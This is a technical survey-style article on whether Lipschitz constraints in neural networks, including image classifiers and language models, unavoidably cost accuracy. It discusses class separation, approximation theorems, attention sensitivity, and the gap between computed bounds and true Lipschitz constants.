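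In a finished model, loose bounds only reduce the number of certificates. During training, they can also reduce accuracy, because an engineer who wants a small computed bound has to restrict the weights more than the true Lipschitz constant requires. For example, a rule that limits the product bound to 4 excludes the two-layer ReLU network with the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, whose product bound is 16, although its true constant is 4. The rule still allows the same function, because a network with both matrices equal to $2I$ computes it with a product bound of 4. Whether accuracy suffers depends on whether such a balanced version exists and whether training finds it.

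For the language models, nobody yet knows how much of the 15-point loss between the limits of 8 and 1 is of this kind. Newhouse and colleagues don't estimate either model's true Lipschitz constant, and the attention and logit scales may also differ between the two. Power iteration on the Jacobian at real texts, which Castin and colleagues used for single attention layers, would give a lower bound on each constant. If the model with norms up to 8 proved highly sensitive on ordinary text, its higher accuracy would depend at least partly on that sensitivity. If its sensitivity were low on every text tested, a better way of computing the bound might recover much of the lost accuracy.

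## Whether the cost is unavoidable

A Lipschitz-constrained network can lose accuracy because the task requires a steep function, because the constrained architecture cannot represent a smooth function that would work, or because training fails to find one. Most theorems on this subject concern only whether a suitable function exists.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classification does not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They assume that images with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, and that an attack moves an image by less than $r$. Let $X_i$ be the set of all images of class $i$, and define

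$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)}{r}.$$

The classifier chooses the class with the smallest value. At an image of class $y$, the value $f_y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$, so moving the image by less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, and $f_y$ remains the smallest. The classifier is therefore correct and stable on every image.

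Yang and colleagues measured the separation between images with different labels in four datasets, defining distance as the largest change in any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two such training images were 0.212 apart. The usual attack limit is 0.031, so a separation of just over 0.062 would have been enough. The other three datasets were also separated enough after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

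These measurements do not show whether the cost is unavoidable for Euclidean certificates. A difference of 0.212 in one colour value guarantees a Euclidean distance of at least 0.212, but two images must be at least 0.282 apart for both to have a certified radius of 36/255. Real photographs differ in many pixels, so their Euclidean distances are probably much larger.

Generalizing from the training images to the whole class is harder, because the formula requires every possible image of each class. If an engineer uses only the training images, the classifier gives each new image the label of the nearest training image. A test image of a cat may be 0.22 from the nearest dog and farther than that from every cat in the training set, and the classifier would then be wrong.

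Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that this problem of generalizing from the training images causes much of the loss. The table compares ordinary training with two robust methods. TRADES penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and robust self-training (RST) combines the training losses on both. Sensitivity is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found near each test image, averaged over the images.

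| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.5 | 86.0 | 23 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.6 | 98.7 | 1.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ordinary | 93.5 | 7.9 | 32,229 |
| Restricted ImageNet | RST | 92.1 | 79.7 | 355 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 426 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.6 | 46.6 | 22 |

On MNIST, the less sensitive network lost no accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, sensitivity fell ninetyfold and clean accuracy fell 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell 8.3 points, although the TRADES network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and about 94% of them under attack. The network could therefore fit the training data with much lower sensitivity, but this did not carry over to new images. Dropout raised its test accuracy to 86.4% on clean images and 49.0%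 under attack. The attack took only ten gradient steps, so a stronger one might lower the accuracy under attack.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data. More data can help, but it takes a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model that trained on 300 million generated images, used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and reached 74% accuracy under attack, without certificates. A scaling law fitted in the same work predicts that this accuracy will plateau near 90%, and that reaching the plateau would take around $10^{30}$ operations, about a billion times as many.

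### The same decision boundary with a smaller slope

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) argues that 1-Lipschitz networks are as expressive as ordinary ones for classification, contrary to what some researchers have claimed. If a network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $g/L$ has constant 1 and predicts the same class as $g$ for every input, so the constraint does not limit how complicated a decision boundary can be. To demonstrate this, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy. This shows that such a network can fit arbitrary labels, but it does not measure accuracy on new images.

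The division requires a finite $L$. Béthune and colleagues consider networks of affine layers and Lipschitz activation functions, which excludes dot-product attention. Their argument still works for a transformer if its token vectors stay in a bounded set. Dividing by a computed bound would be useless in practice, though, because with a bound of $10^{110}$, every logit would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

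Division also leaves every image as close to the decision boundary as before, so it does not show that a network can have large certified radii without losing accuracy. Béthune and colleagues prove that, even when two classes do not overlap, a classifier that maximizes the average signed margin (counting margins on misclassified examples as negative) can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half.

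Part of the reported drop in accuracy comes from the temperature in the training loss, because at the default setting easy examples keep too much influence. After adjusting the temperature, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network.

The loss in next-token prediction depends on the probabilities, so keeping the same decision boundary is not enough. With two possible tokens and a logit gap of 4, the first has a probability of 98%. Dividing the logits by 100 reduces this to 51%. Multiplying them by 100 before the softmax restores both the probability and the original Lipschitz constant of the logits. Béthune and colleagues accept that a Lipschitz limit restricts regression, where the size of the output matters. It also matters in language modelling.

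### What the approximation theorems assume

An architecture made of 1-Lipschitz layers might represent only some 1-Lipschitz functions. Anil, Lucas and Grosse addressed this in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) for GroupSort networks. They proved that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set if it meets two conditions:

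- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the family also belong to it.
- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family takes those values there.

The second condition supplies functions that match the target at two points. Taking the minimum of many such functions gives one that matches the target at a chosen point and nowhere exceeds it by more than a small error. The maximum of these new functions, over many chosen points, is then close to the target everywhere.

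GroupSort meets the first condition because sorting two numbers returns their maximum and minimum, so the network only has to compute two functions side by side and sort their outputs. Combining the functions this way keeps the weights within their limits when those limits use the largest-coordinate norm, but can exceed spectral-norm limits. For example, two 1 by 1 matrices with the entry 1 each have spectral norm 1, but stacking them gives a column with spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral-norm limits can approximate every such function.

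Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a Euclidean result for residual networks with ReLU. Suppose a layer receives two values $f$ and $g$. With $W=(-1,\,1)/\sqrt2$, it computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}f\\g\end{pmatrix}-2W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W\begin{pmatrix}f\\g\end{pmatrix}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}\max(f,g)\\\min(f,g)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer is 1-Lipschitz and does the same job as sorting. The first theorem allows unlimited width and depth, but it leaves the norm of the input matrix unrestricted and covers only the networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz, a condition an engineer can't enforce layer by layer. A second theorem removes this problem by placing norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers, and it holds even when the width is fixed.

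Furuya and colleagues extended the first of these results to transformers with gradient-step attention. The target function must be scalar, 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context, and the tokens must lie in a bounded set. The theorem covers contexts of any length, but the condition on the context is restrictive for retrieval. Changes in the context are measured by the average distance that tokens move, so if one of $n$ tokens moves by 1, the target may change by at most $C/n$. A function that reads one fact from a single token in a 1,000-token text, and changes by 1 when that token moves by 1, needs $C$ to be at least 1,000, and the required $C$ grows with the length of the text, so no fixed $C$ works for every length.

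None of these results covers all the outputs of a classifier or language model in the Euclidean norm without further work. Murari and colleagues report an extension to vector outputs, but Brau and colleagues, who cite the same paper, call the general case unknown. The scalar proof does not carry over directly because vectors have no natural maximum or minimum. A separate network can always be run for each output, as *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) does for differential equations. This multiplies the number of neurons by the number of outputs, and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant by up to the square root of the number of outputs. The square root is about 3 for ten image classes and 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

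Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function can also require an impossibly large network. Suppose the inputs have $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1, with grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1 along each axis. A 1-Lipschitz function can take the value 0.25 or −0.25 at each of the $3^d$ points independently. A network that can approximate all such functions with error below 0.25 needs different weights for each combination of values, so its weights must take up at least $3^d$ bits. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, this number has 1,466 digits. Real labels are far more regular than these functions, but the theorems do not establish how large a network real labels need or whether gradient descent would find it.

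### One token that reverses the answer

Some tasks require a large change in output when one token changes. In a film review, replacing "very" with "hardly" in "very good" should reverse the predicted sentiment. Parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is an extreme example because changing any bit reverses the answer.

Even so, such tasks do not require a large Lipschitz constant. If parity has the outputs 1 and −1, two strings with different answers are at least 1 apart in Euclidean distance, so a constant of 2 is enough for strings of any length. In the film review, suppose the two embeddings are 1 apart and the margin must go from 4 in favour of one class to 4 in favour of the other. The margin then changes by 8, so the constant must be at least $8/\sqrt2\approx5.7$.

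The separated-data argument gives a general limit for next-token prediction. Measure the distance between two texts of the same length by the largest RMS change in any token's embedding. Two different texts are then at least $s$ apart, where $s$ is the smallest distance between two embeddings in the vocabulary. If all the desired logits lie between $-B$ and $B$, none of them changes by more than $2B$. A function with Lipschitz constant at most

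$$\frac{2B}{s},$$

measured by the RMS change in the logits, can therefore produce exactly the desired logits for every text. With $B=20$ and $s=0.1$, this is 400. Nothing in the task requires a constant of $10^{110}$, although a network that achieves 400 could be enormous or impossible to train.

The same reasoning suggests that the bound itself may not be why the language model with a bound of 10 has low accuracy. In the model's RMS norms, a Lipschitz constant of only about 0.02 is enough for swapping two orthogonal embeddings to reverse a margin of 4. The restrictions on individual layers, including the narrow range of attention scores, are a more likely cause.

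Attention itself makes it hard for one token in a long input to affect the output. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Michael Hahn (2020) proved that if the weights are fixed, changing one earlier token in an $n$-token input changes the final position's output by at most a constant divided by $n$. The proof assumes that the token vectors are bounded and that the feed-forward layers have bounded slopes. This limits the range of the attention scores, so each key's weight is at most a constant over $n$. After the first layer, the vector at the changed token's position may differ greatly, but the vectors at all other positions differ only by about $1/n$. Averaging these vectors in the next layer again changes the other positions by about $1/n$. Each further layer increases the constant but keeps the factor $1/n$.

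For long strings, a transformer of this kind gives nearly equal probabilities to strings with opposite parity, so it cannot be confidently right about both. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that it can still choose the right answer every time, because even a tiny logit gap can have the correct sign. Layer normalization without the small constant $\epsilon$ can enlarge this gap, but it has no Lipschitz bound.

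Retrieval can avoid the limit much more easily, because the range of attention scores a head needs to pick out one token grows only like $\log n$. Image classification hardly faces this problem, since changing one patch seldom changes what a picture shows.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use average sensitivity to explain why parity is also hard to learn. A function's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that reverse its answer, averaged over all inputs. For 1,000 bits, it is 1,000 for parity and about 25 for deciding whether most bits are 1. It is only 6 for retrieving one of 1,024 stored bits using a ten-bit address. The selected bit contributes 1, because changing it always changes the answer, and the address bits contribute 5, because changing any one of them changes the answer half the time.

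"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that as inputs get longer, transformers that compute highly sensitive functions need large weights, normalization that strongly amplifies small differences, or weight settings so isolated that a small change destroys the function. Training therefore favours less sensitive functions. Intermediate steps can remove this obstacle. To compute parity, for example, a model can write down the running result after each bit, so that each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit.

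Hahn and Rofin's result also applies to ordinary transformers, so it alone does not show how much harder a Lipschitz constraint makes it to compute sensitive functions. But the constraint restricts larger weights and steeper normalization, which are two ways to compute such functions.

### Smooth fitting of noisy labels

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that smoothness can require a larger model. With $n$ training examples, about $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit the labels. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes about $nd$ parameters. If a model with $p$ parameters fits the training labels clearly better than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

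$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits the noise.

The theorem uses squared error and assumes that the labels contain noise that cannot be predicted from the input. The inputs, scaled to length about 1, must come from a distribution on which every smooth function takes nearly the same value for most inputs, as on a high-dimensional sphere. A mixture of a limited number of such distributions also works. The weights must be bounded, and the output must depend smoothly on them.

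For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 times 3,072, or about 154 million. The LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters has more parameters than this. For ImageNet at full resolution, $nd$ is about 190 billion, so the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of around 10 for a model with two billion parameters. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and natural images probably vary in far fewer than 150,528 independent ways. The requirement does not apply to a model that does not fit the wrong labels.

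For the same reason, the law has little relevance to ordinary language-model training. Many different tokens can follow the same text, so the labels are very noisy. A model that sees most texts once learns next-token probabilities and memorizes few specific continuations, so its loss does not fall below the noise level. A retrieval task with one correct answer has no label noise, so the theorem does not apply there.

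### A moderate constant behind a large bound

A language model's true Lipschitz constant may be moderate even if its computed bound is huge. Besides measuring Jacobians at real texts, researchers could search for the input where the model's output changes fastest. Luo and colleagues do a similar search with gradient-based optimization to check the Lipschitz constants of activation functions.

Suppose such a search found a largest slope of 50 in the language model whose bound is $10^{110}$. The search could have missed a much steeper region, so only a better upper bound could show that the constant is moderate. Finding a slope of a million would show that the model is steep somewhere, but its accuracy might not depend on that steepness, because the steep region could lie among vectors that correspond to no text.

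Comparing real texts would help to separate these cases. For two texts that differ in one token, the change in the logits divided by the distance between the embeddings is a lower bound on the constant, and it measures sensitivity that the model uses on text. If these ratios stayed below 100 while slopes at points between the texts' embeddings reached a million, training could in principle smooth the function at those points without changing any prediction. Retrieval tasks allow a clean version of this test, because changing the one relevant fact in a long text should move the logits enough to alter the answer, while changing an irrelevant fact should hardly move them.

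A loose bound cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy on images. Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity on actual pairs of inputs, and on CIFAR-10 the more accurate network was about 19 times as sensitive as the TRADES network. A direct test for language models would be to train the same architecture under two constraints that allow the same true Lipschitz constant, one using the product of layer bounds and the other a tighter calculation. Any gain in accuracy with the tighter calculation would show how much of the loss came from how the bound was computed.
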